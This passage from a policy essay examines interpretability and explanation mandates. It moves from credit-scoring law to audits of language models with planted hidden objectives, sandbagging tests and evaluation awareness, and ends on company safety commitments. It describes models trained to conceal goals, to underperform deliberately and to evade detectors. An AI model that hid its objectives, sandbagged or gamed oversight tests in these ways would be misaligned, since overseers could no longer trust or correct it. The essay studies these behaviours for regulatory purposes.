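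The essay also describes a customer whose credit limit American Express cut because other people who shopped where he did had repaid badly. The explanation told him something about the decision, but not which shops to avoid. The essay argues that regulators should let lenders choose their methods as long as they can give clear reasons, much as fuel-economy rules let carmakers decide how to build engines. This is a sensible defence of performance standards, but it depends on someone checking the reasons.

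### Banning opacity where it brings no benefit

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would rather lenders did not try to explain opaque models. In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement for US senators, she proposes banning such models from decisions that deeply affect someone's life, unless nobody can build an equally accurate interpretable model for the task. The ban would cover at least bail, parole, home loans and many medical decisions.

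Rudin distinguishes between raw data, such as images and text, and tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet. Very complex models do much better than simple ones on raw data. Tabular problems usually involve an uncertain outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay, and she argues that complexity does not improve accuracy there. Her laboratory helped develop a model that neurologists use to estimate the risk of seizures in critically ill patients. The neurologists award points for patterns in a patient's brain activity, add them up and look up the total in a table. The model fits on an index card, and Rudin says it is as accurate as any opaque model anyone could build from the same data.

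In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO, with Google and several universities, ran a competition to predict loan defaults. The organisers told entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it, because they did not believe an interpretable one could be accurate. Newer algorithms have produced models for the same data that match the accuracy of deep learning and fit on an index card. Rudin designs interpretable models, so she has an interest in this argument, but the near-tie in Equifax's test also supports it.

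Her rule is largely technology-following. It takes effect only where someone can already build an interpretable model that performs as well as an opaque one, so it would speed up the adoption of such models more than their invention. Frontier language models would be exempt, since nobody can build an interpretable equivalent. A company with a profitable opaque model would benefit if no equivalent appeared. Carmakers in the early 1960s were in a similar position, because they had to fit exhaust controls only once someone else's device worked.

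The credit law is stricter than Rudin's rule, because a lender that cannot give accurate reasons must not use the model, however well it predicts. Under a literal reading of Rudin's rule, a bank could keep XGBoost because it beat NeuroDecision by 0.003. Regulators could prevent this by ignoring small differences in accuracy. They could also make the company prove that it had searched properly for an interpretable model, which would force some research. But then, like the EPA in 1972, they would have to decide whether a failed attempt had been serious.

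### Europe's right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious consequences for a person. Article 22 allows them only in certain cases, such as when the person explicitly consents, and normally gives the person a right to human review. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved." Only the preamble, which is not binding, mentions a right to an explanation of an individual decision, and lawyers argued for years over whether that right existed.

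A company can avoid much of the duty to explain by having an employee make the final decision, although regulators say a token signature is not enough. The law gives companies that do this no particular reason to choose models people can understand.

It did influence research, however. In 2018 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a way to meet the law's aims in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. A counterfactual explanation tells people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. If *x* is the applicant's data, *f* the model and *y*′ the score she needs, the method looks for alternative data *x*′ that minimise

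λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

The first term penalises missing the required score, and the second, *d*, measures how much her data would have to change. Increasing λ makes reaching the score more important. For the applicant in the earlier example, one answer is that she would have got the loan with no debts in collection. Another is that she would have got it with one debt in collection and no card balance, which would make *h*₁ 7, *h*₂ 6 and her score exactly 600. Waiting for her account to age would never be enough by itself, although the first method ranked account history above her card balance.

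This is useful to her, and the lender can confirm each statement by running the model again. But, as the paper's title says, nobody has to look inside the model. A legal demand for explanations led researchers to a method that makes understanding the model less necessary. Developers under a loosely worded interpretability mandate would have a strong incentive to look for a similar shortcut. The method also became popular with researchers before there was much evidence that it helps people. In 2021, Mark Keane and colleagues reviewed 100 counterfactual methods and found that few had been tested on users.

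The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of the legal argument in two cases about credit scores. In 2023 it held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so a credit bureau cannot simply refer people to the lender. The second case, decided in February 2025, began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court ruled that the bureau had failed to give her meaningful information or adequately explain why it could not. She asked another court to enforce that ruling, and that court asked the CJEU what the bureau had to provide.

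According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the bureau must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is effectively a counterfactual explanation. If the bureau believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which will weigh the bureau's interests against the customer's. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

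This ruling makes it harder for companies to give only vague explanations. The provision on trade secrets would suit an interpretability mandate well, since developers will not want to publish the details of their models. But Europeans waited almost seven years after the GDPR took effect to learn what a six-word phrase in it required. Meanwhile, companies had little reason to invest in better explanations, because they could not know whether a court would demand them. A law that required developers to "understand" a model might take just as long to clarify.

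### A deadline slips in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. Article 13 requires the developer to make such a system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it properly. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses such a system to make a decision about them. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

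Dividing the work this way avoids one of the mistakes shown in Laufer and colleagues' model, where a rule that binds only the specialist lets the general-purpose developer do less. But neither article requires an account of the features and circuits inside a network. "Sufficiently transparent" could mean almost anything until someone turns it into a test, and the Act left most of that work to technical standards. A developer that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the law. In 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

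Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. In July 2025 several dozen large European companies asked for a two-year pause, and a Commission spokesman replied that there would be none. In November the Commission proposed a delay. Its main official reason was that the standards and guidance were late. It also said that many member states had been slow to appoint supervisory authorities. It argued that applying the duties before these were in place would make compliance much more expensive than lawmakers had intended.

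The amendment adopted in 2026 delayed the duties for uses such as lending and hiring by 16 months, to December 2027. It delayed the duties for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, by a year, to August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from the main requirements, so its start date is less clear, but it can have little effect until the rules on what counts as high-risk apply.

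The official reasons are fairly persuasive, since it would be unfair to fine a company for failing an unfinished test. But the companies also got most of what they had asked for, four months after the Commission ruled it out. Kleit's account of time-inconsistent regulation fits well, because enforcement looked much more costly as the date approached than when lawmakers chose that date. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 were in the same position as Chrysler when fuel-economy rules were relaxed in the 1980s. When the EPA postponed the exhaust standards, it set interim limits so that carmakers still had to make cleaner cars, but the European delay came with no interim standard of explanation.

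The deadline slipped because the measurement was not ready. Lenders already knew how to explain a credit model when the Act passed, so gaps in the science contributed little to the delay. An interpretability mandate for frontier models would depend on a test and a scientific method, neither of which exists, so its first deadline would be even harder to meet.

### From one refusal to a whole model

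A credit model is much easier to explain than a frontier model. It has perhaps 30 inputs, each with a plain meaning, and one output. The lender can rank the reasons for a refusal with 30 extra calculations. A language model takes in text, where the effect of each word depends on all the others, and produces more text one fragment at a time. Many studies of its internal workings look at the prediction of a single fragment, and Orgad and colleagues warn that the findings may not carry over to longer answers.

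Size is only part of the problem. The tiny network above can receive an enormous number of different applications, but its designer can prove that an extra debt in collection never raises any applicant's score. A regulator would like a similar guarantee about deception, covering every case. The proof is possible because people already know which way each factor should affect the score and can build the network accordingly. Nobody can say which way the seventh word of a prompt should push a model's answer, or write an equally simple constraint that would keep the model honest.

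Explanations of past decisions are also easier to check than assurances about future behaviour. An applicant refused credit because of two debts in collection knows whether she has them, and she has a reason to complain if the lender is wrong. Researchers have shown that post-hoc methods can give misleading explanations even of small models. If a developer wrongly reports that a frontier model has no tendency to deceive, there may be nobody in the applicant's position to notice, and the first sign of the mistake could be the harm that testing was supposed to prevent.

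## Experiments on what interpretability tests measure

A regulator can test the method behind a developer's claim that its model is honest, even if it cannot check the claim itself, by giving investigators a model with a known fault and counting how often they find it. Other tests score the interpretability tools themselves, mostly sparse autoencoders, on how well they represent a network's activity. A technology-forcing law would need to base its standard on a score from one of these tests, as car emissions standards used grams per mile in 1970. The score would be useful only if raising it made models safer.

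### Finding a hidden objective

The planted-flaw audit that Amodei described is probably the best known of these experiments. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published it in 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. The researchers gave their model a hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, even if that meant exploiting the scorers' mistakes. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, and it also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents. They also trained it to conceal the objective.

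Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of them found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench*. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages, much as a customer would.

It is harder to say how much the interpretability tools contributed. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) describes teams identifying the objective by inspecting which autoencoder features were active. But the successful teams also tried to elicit the objective from the model and searched the training data, which included the documents about the biases. The fourth team had neither the weights nor the training data, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more. The exercise also used only one altered model, so it does not provide a detection rate that lawmakers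 could adopt.

### Fifty-six altered models

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test from 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For instance, one version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invents citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour by training the model on either conversations that displayed it or documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

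An automated investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, examined each altered model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of a run it could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
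| Chat, plus a second AI model that writes varied openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a second AI model that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a second AI model that writes passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools did not use the model's internal activity. Five others examined or changed it, and whether they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. On models that learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession, these internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models that received the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

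Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. One model was sceptical about AI regulation whenever it discussed specific legislation. The investigator identified this in only one of 16 runs using chat alone, but in eight when it also had an autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. It did better still with two of the tools that worked from outside the model, identifying the scepticism in 15 runs with each.

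The autoencoder sometimes surfaced a clue that the investigator failed to use. For a model that cheats on programming tests, it surfaced a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator still asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable investigators to do somewhat better, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, cites another study in which internal tools gave automated investigators no clear advantage.

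A mandate that rewarded developers for finding planted flaws might therefore lead them to spend most of the money on better questioning. That would be a problem if questioning failed on a model that can hide what it would do later, and these altered models are probably too poor at concealment to test whether it would.

### A standard with 50 altered models

A law might set up the test as follows. A government laboratory secretly alters 50 copies of a model, and the developer's method finds the flaw in 45. The detection rate is 45/50, or 90 per cent. Because 50 is a fairly small sample, the method's long-run rate on such models could be higher or lower. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of models and *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, a standard formula for the range is

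(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

which gives 79 to 96 per cent. If the developer found 450 flaws in 500 models, the range would narrow to between 87 and 92 per cent.

This uncertainty matters when a company has billions of dollars at stake. With a pass mark of 45 out of 50, the chance of passing depends on the method's true detection rate.

| True detection rate | Chance of passing |
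|---|---|
| 80% | 5% |
| 85% | 22% |
| 90% | 62% |
| 95% | 96% |

A method that really finds 90 per cent of these flaws would fail the test more than a third of the time. A developer whose method finds 80 per cent could keep applying, and would have about a 39 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts with fresh sets of models. The regulator would need to limit attempts or raise the pass mark for repeat attempts.

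At its 58 per cent success rate, the best tool in *AuditBench* would find about 29 of the 50 flaws. A 90 per cent standard would therefore be technology-forcing, at least for tools like those tested there. The range of 79 to 96 per cent, however, applies only if the next flawed model comes from the same laboratory, with flaws planted by the same methods and drawn from the same list. If a flaw arises by accident and nobody has thought to plant anything like it, the method's chance of finding it could be anywhere from zero to 100 per cent, and testing 5,000 planted flaws instead of 50 would not reduce that uncertainty.

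Even the method used to plant flaws in a model makes a large difference to how often they are found. Across the tools in *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent for the hardest, although the groups had the same 14 planted behaviours.

Szablewski and colleagues studied this problem by training 61 "model organisms," or deliberately altered models, from two small models with about a billion parameters each. The quirks they added were harmless: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted their seven training methods so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to find the quirks with four interpretability techniques, with very uneven success. Quirks were often harder to find when they had been mixed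 into the model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a real flaw would arise, than when they had been added afterwards. The researchers conclude that their results cast "substantial doubt" on using current model organisms to judge interpretability methods.

Their models are tiny compared with frontier models, and silly quirks may differ from dangerous ones. But the result fits the simple explanation that brief, concentrated training on one behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of the network, so an investigator may be detecting traces of that training rather than the flaw itself. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention this as a limitation of their own models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with natural ones.

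The laboratory would also have to check that its planted flaws were present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 *AuditBench* models, using criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its stated behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unaltered model did. Only seven passed. If the same proportion held for the 50 models in the legal test, about 23 would barely have the flaw, and an excellent method might fail the test for not finding it. Planting a flaw can also damage a model in other ways, which could make the model easier to spot. According to *How to train your model organism* (2026), earlier studies mostly measured whether the behaviour appeared, and less often whether the model was otherwise normal.

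### False alarms

A method could find all 50 flaws by labeling every model flawed, so the test also needs models without flaws. Marks and colleagues' exercise had none, and *AuditBench*'s main results do not include a false-alarm rate.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its partners for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models, of which two sandbagged and three were sound but had harmless oddities. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers, with access to the models' internal activity. It caught one, missed the other and wrongly accused all three sound models. After another 80 person-hours, in which it could also retrain the models, it had classified two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get two or three right on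 average, so the result is not encouraging, though the researchers acknowledge that five models are far too few for a reliable error rate.

The exercise also suggested that restoring a sandbagging model's performance is easier than detecting the sandbagging. Training such a model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance on that test. The same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A regulator that only wanted to know what a model could do might therefore require this training before every capability test, without having to determine which models were sandbagging.

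Another experiment had an AI investigator read a model's answers and either describe its hidden quirk or conclude that it had none. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports that the investigator correctly concluded that an unaltered Llama model had no quirk in only 49 per cent of trials with one set of instructions and 53 per cent with another. It usually erred by reporting a vague, harmless-sounding goal that could apply to almost any model. *Did you lie?* (2026) finds that simple methods based on a model's answers about itself often make too many errors for real audits.

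False alarms matter more when real flaws are rare. Suppose ten models in every 1,000 have a serious flaw, and a method detects 90 per cent of flawed models but also flags 10 per cent of sound ones. It will flag nine flawed models and 99 sound ones, so only one flagged model in 12 will have a serious flaw. If it flags half of the sound models, the figure falls to about one in 56. A developer would have good grounds to challenge a ban based on such evidence, and the regulator would soon be under pressure to ignore the alarms.

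### What autoencoder scores measure

A regulator could avoid planted flaws altogether and score the tools that developers use to describe their models. Sparse autoencoders already come with several scores. If *x* is a layer's activity, *x̂* the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and *z* the list of feature strengths, training usually tries to minimise the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activity and the copy. Researchers often report it as explained variance, which is 100 per cent for a perfect copy and zero for a copy no better than always guessing the average. The second term, the sum of the feature strengths, penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once. A larger λ produces a sparser description but usually a less accurate copy. Researchers often report sparsity as the number of features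 active at a time, perhaps 160 out of more than 70,000.

Neither score measures whether a person could understand the features, so researchers also use automated explanation scores. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description, such as "names of legal documents." A language model then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active, and the score measures how often the predictions are right. The score depends on which passages are used for the test. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores when the researchers tested descriptions only on random passages than when they also included passages where the feature was most active.

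A more serious problem is that these scores can be high when the autoencoder has found very little. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data with 3,200 known features, compressed into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, four leading types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. They nearly always found the common features and missed the rare ones. This is worrying for a safety test because a feature involved in planning a deception might be active very rarely.

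The same researchers then studied real language models, whose true features are unknown. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions they had partly fixed at random values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the partly random versions scored 0.87 for explanations, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. On a test of whether changing a feature changes the intended fact, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. In one of the partly random versions, features could still move up to about 37 degrees from their starting directions, which leaves room for some learning. But a score that barely distinguishes that version from a fully trained autoencoder is a poor basis for a legal standard.

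Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. A model with random weights has learned nothing and writes gibberish. Yet autoencoders trained on such models often had similar explanation scores and reconstruction errors to autoencoders trained on properly trained models. The gap was smaller for larger models, up to about 7 billion parameters, which is a problem for a rule aimed at frontier models.

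Heap and colleagues suggest that the order comes partly from language. Most words are rare, so text is already sparse before it enters the network, and random weights may preserve much of that sparsity. The features from random models tended to respond to one or a few words, whereas those from trained models became more abstract in the later layers. A measure of abstractness might therefore distinguish trained models from random ones, although the researchers regard theirs as only a rough indication.

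### Usefulness as a test

Researchers have also judged autoencoders by whether they help with a practical task. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing whether they helped detect harmful intent in users' requests. A simple probe on the model's raw activations did better than probes that used autoencoder features, including on kinds of request that differed from the training examples. The team then gave autoencoder research a lower priority. The comparison is fair for known dangers, but it is weaker evidence about dangers that nobody has thought to build a probe for, where autoencoders are supposed to have an advantage.

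Wider benchmarks have given mixed results. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues published SAEBench, which scores autoencoders on eight measures. They found that improvements in the usual proxy metrics did not reliably improve results on practical tasks. One type of autoencoder did slightly worse on the usual metrics but much better at separating concepts. MIB, another 2025 benchmark, tests whether methods can find the circuit behind a behaviour and where a network represents a given variable. Autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons at locating variables. Orgad and colleagues welcome MIB because researchers previously had no common way to compare methods for these tasks. They also mention AxBench, on which plain prompting and further training often beat interpretability methods at controlling a model's output.

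These benchmarks are useful to researchers, who can change them when they find a fault, but a statute is harder to change and gives developers a reason to look for faults and keep quiet about them. An explained-variance target, for instance, would reward work on the wrong features. In a hypothetical network where 100 common features account for 90 per cent of the variance and 900 rare ones for the rest, a developer who recovered the common features would score 90 per cent. Recovering the 100 rare features most relevant to deception would add only about one more point, so a developer judged on the score would have little reason to look for them.

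An average explanation score would be even easier to raise. Suppose an autoencoder has 10,000 features with an average score of 0.75. Adding another 10,000 that each respond to a single word and average 0.95 would raise the overall score to 0.85. From the added features, the developer would learn only where particular words, such as "Tuesday," appear in the text its model reads. A developer can also make an unacceptable model's explanations look acceptable.

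Planted-flaw tests are harder to game in this way because investigators must give an answer that can be wrong. If lawmakers want a single number, the best available is the detection rate, reported with the false-alarm rate. Reconstruction and explanation scores are better suited to research.

### Protecting the test

Volkswagen could program its cars to recognise an emissions test because the procedure was fixed and public. A regulator could make it harder for AI developers to do the same by keeping the planted flaws secret and replacing them regularly. The laboratory's method of planting flaws would also have to be secret, since a detector can learn the traces of a particular training method. Stanovsky and colleagues describe a similar problem with ordinary AI benchmarks, on which models often succeed by using accidental patterns in the test data. Regular replacement would be expensive,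 because each new set of models would need to be checked, and only seven of 13 *AuditBench* models passed those checks. Replacing the flaws would also make results hard to compare from year to year.

Using independent testers would remove the developer's most obvious opportunity to choose favourable results, but the testers would need more access than a chat window provides. The best tools in *AuditBench* worked without the weights, but they relied on ways of prompting a model that companies do not always offer to customers. Several of the techniques that Szablewski and colleagues tested compare the altered model with the original, and Taylor and colleagues gave their investigators a weaker model that they knew to be sound. Testers of a frontier model would have no original certified as sound to compare it with. A law could at least give them the weights, the training data and versions saved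 during training, so that they could see when a suspicious feature appeared. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists access for outsiders, protection of test data and verifiable audits among the problems that still need technical work.

A ban on training against the test is important but hard to define. AISI's *Interpretability* research agenda lists as an open question how much lie detectors weaken when developers train models against them, and notes that this could happen unintentionally. A developer might never use the official detector in training and still select for models that evade it. If the detector misses 10 per cent of flawed models and each attempt is independent, a developer that discards each rejected version and tries again will need about ten attempts, on average, to get a flawed one approved. Similar versions might well get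 the same result, so the attempts may not be independent, but the ban should clearly cover repeated selection as well as training.

Too broad a ban on training with deception detectors would do harm, because developers should use what they learn about deception to fix it. The regulator could let them train with some detectors and reserve others for the official test. That would help only if the official detectors relied on different signs, since otherwise a model that learned to evade one detector might evade them all. The regulator would also have to verify how developers trained their models, and Reuel and colleagues list verification of training data as an unsolved problem. Random inspections and whistleblower protections would help, but they would not prove compliance.

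### Proving that a danger is absent

Even perfect safeguards against gaming the test would not show that an approved model had no dangerous mechanism. Behavioural tests cannot show this either. If a model behaves well in all of *n* randomly chosen trials, a regulator can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be one in 1,000, which is a million failures a day for a model that answers a billion requests a day. The estimate also fails if the model behaves differently in conditions that the trials did not include.

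Interpretability might do better because a mechanism can be visible in a network before it causes harm. Barez and colleagues cite models that researchers trained to behave well until a particular trigger appeared. Ordinary tests missed the hidden behaviour, but other researchers could detect it from the models' activations. The result is encouraging, although this flaw was also planted.

An unsuccessful search is informative only if it covers most of the places where a flaw could be. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that finds no deception circuit after examining 30 per cent of a model's computations. If the regulator thought beforehand that there was a 20 per cent chance of such a circuit, and that it was equally likely to be anywhere in the model, the search should lower that estimate only to about 15 per cent. Covering 90 per cent would lower it to about 2 per cent. Nobody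 knows how to measure the share of a frontier model that a search has covered, so the regulator could not do this calculation.

Many searches also examine a substitute for the model, such as a sparse autoencoder or a larger replacement network of the same kind. Two networks can produce the same output by different methods, so the model might contain a deception circuit that its substitute lacks. A more accurate substitute reduces this risk but does not remove it.

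Even a thorough explanation may turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on a type of abstract algebra. In 2023, researchers proposed an explanation of how these networks worked. In 2024, others argued that it was incomplete and offered a different one, and a third group later found gaps in both. The networks were far simpler than any commercial language model, and nobody was trying to hide anything in them.

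Orgad and colleagues wrote in 2026 that verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms was "largely unsolved," even for models whose weights are public. Barez and colleagues reached much the same view in a later survey, and also found no widely accepted standards for evaluating interpretability methods. The two papers share some authors, so the second is more an update than an independent confirmation. Still, none of the newer experiments on planted flaws comes close to solving the problem.

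Barez and colleagues would generally let developers deploy models that meet practical safety thresholds, without requiring complete understanding. They worry that waiting would delay useful products and the lessons learned from using them. They make an exception for special cases such as high-stakes uses, which supporters of a mandate would say include frontier models. Either side could accept their advice that developers report how much they examined and with which tools. A developer might report, for example, that it found no deception circuit among the 10 per cent of connections with the most estimated influence. Developers could meet a legal duty to report this now, but a duty to show that no deception circuit exists would keep every frontier model off the market.

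## Company commitments and investment without a legal mandate

In an April 2025 essay, Amodei forecast that a reliable "MRI for AI" that worked even on very advanced models would arrive within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Gülen's *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (2025) took its headline from the 2027 goal.

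The dates are compatible if 2027 was a hopeful target, or if detecting "most model problems" is a much lower standard than diagnosing a very advanced model. A method that found 60 per cent of known problems would arguably meet the goal but be a poor basis for clearing a model for release. Either way, Amodei thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist by 2026 or 2027, at least three years before the earliest date in his forecast for interpretability.

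This forecast is a rough baseline for judging a mandate, but it is one executive's estimate, based largely on recent successes. He noted that a year earlier researchers could not identify millions of concepts inside a network or trace its reasoning. Success at finding concepts does not guarantee similar progress in detecting faults.

### Progress towards the 2027 goal

Eighteen months later, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, its public list of safety targets, does not include the 2027 goal. In the edition of 19 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) says that interpretability has become an important part of how it assesses its models' alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend). It also says that all its recent system cards, which describe new models and their tests, include interpretability evidence.

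This shows that Anthropic uses the methods regularly, but not how well they work. A company could include interpretability in every system card and still miss most problems. To show that it could detect most of them, Anthropic would have to publish a detection rate, and audits of models with deliberately planted flaws have so far given little reason to expect a high one.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour less reassuring. When researchers suppressed internal representations connected with that recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Interpretability had usefully shown that the behavioural results made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was. Anthropic still judged the model an improvement on its predecessors and released it.

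Other leading developers relied less on internal evidence that year. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI looked for deception mainly in the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Google DeepMind tested whether its Gemini models had the skills they would need to deceive their developers, such as evading oversight. Neither approach requires understanding the network's activations.

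### A promise to stop

Some developers have also tried a private version of technology forcing. A company names a dangerous capability in advance, lists the safeguards it would need, and promises to stop if a model acquires the capability before the safeguards are ready. Chris Painter is policy director at METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities and helped devise these commitments. In a 2025 talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, he said that some of the safeguards might not be technically possible yet. He also thought the arrangement should be acceptable to people who doubt the dangers, because they give up little if the capabilities never appear.

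Anthropic published the first such policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed some ability to act on their own, and ASL-4 was for more dangerous models. Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever its ability to build more capable models got ahead of its ability to meet the safety requirements.

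The policy included a margin for error. Anthropic planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the computing power at which a model would become dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, for example, the tests should give a warning from 100 units. A model that avoids the warning at 99 units would be tested again at 396, when there is still time to stop before 600.

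Anthropic left ASL-4 for later, but warned when it announced the policy that ASL-4 might require methods that were "unsolved research problems today," such as using interpretability to demonstrate that a model was unlikely to behave catastrophically. Amodei went further in a speech to governments at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023. According to *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, he thought ASL-4 would probably require "a detailed and precise understanding of what is going on inside the model." These statements in effect outlined an interpretability mandate that Anthropic would impose on itself.

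People had the same hopes for the sketch as for a legal mandate. The essay *RSPs are pauses done right* describes a scenario in which developers either solve mechanistic interpretability well enough to show that their models are safe, or have to stop building larger ones and move resources into interpretability until they solve it. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the first aim of such policies was to create "forcing functions" for work on reducing risk.

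Some evidence suggests that the policies affected hiring. Amodei told the summit that several teams at Anthropic, including interpretability, had "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to prepare for ASL-3. Painter had seen companies put more staff and attention into safety and security after adopting a policy, because their leaders realised that this work might one day delay new models. Both men helped to create the policies they praised, and neither gave figures or compared these companies with similar ones that had no policy. But their accounts fit the economic theory, in which a company does more research when failure would delay a product.

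### Filters arrived, understanding did not

Anthropic met its first demanding deadline when it put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025. In a review the following February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the policy had pushed it to develop them. The main achievement was a set of increasingly accurate classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one.

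Classifiers are useful, but developers can build them without understanding the model, as with the filters that Russell's behavioural rules would have encouraged. Anthropic had a good reason to build them, since ASL-3 was mostly about misuse. The policy is therefore decent evidence that a self-imposed deadline can speed up engineering on a fairly well-defined problem, but hardly any evidence that a deadline can produce a science of neural networks.

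The interpretability requirement disappeared before it applied. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to write the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, say that the company never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards. By 2025 the nearest equivalent required the company to write an "affirmative case" once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company would have to identify the main risks of such a model pursuing harmful goals and explain how it had reduced them. Interpretability could have supplied some of the evidence, but so could monitoring or behavioural tests.

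Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy too. In 2024 it extended the maximum interval between tests from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to secure the sixfold margin, because its techniques could not predict capabilities that precisely. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it dropped sophisticated insiders from the threats the security standard had to cover. Each change was fairly small and had a practical explanation. But a regulator that eased a standard in the month it took effect would attract suspicion, and Anthropic was easing a standard that it had to meet itself.

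That double role became awkward as models improved. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for the affirmative case. It conceded that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, removing the threshold and the duty to write an affirmative case.

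### The 2026 revision

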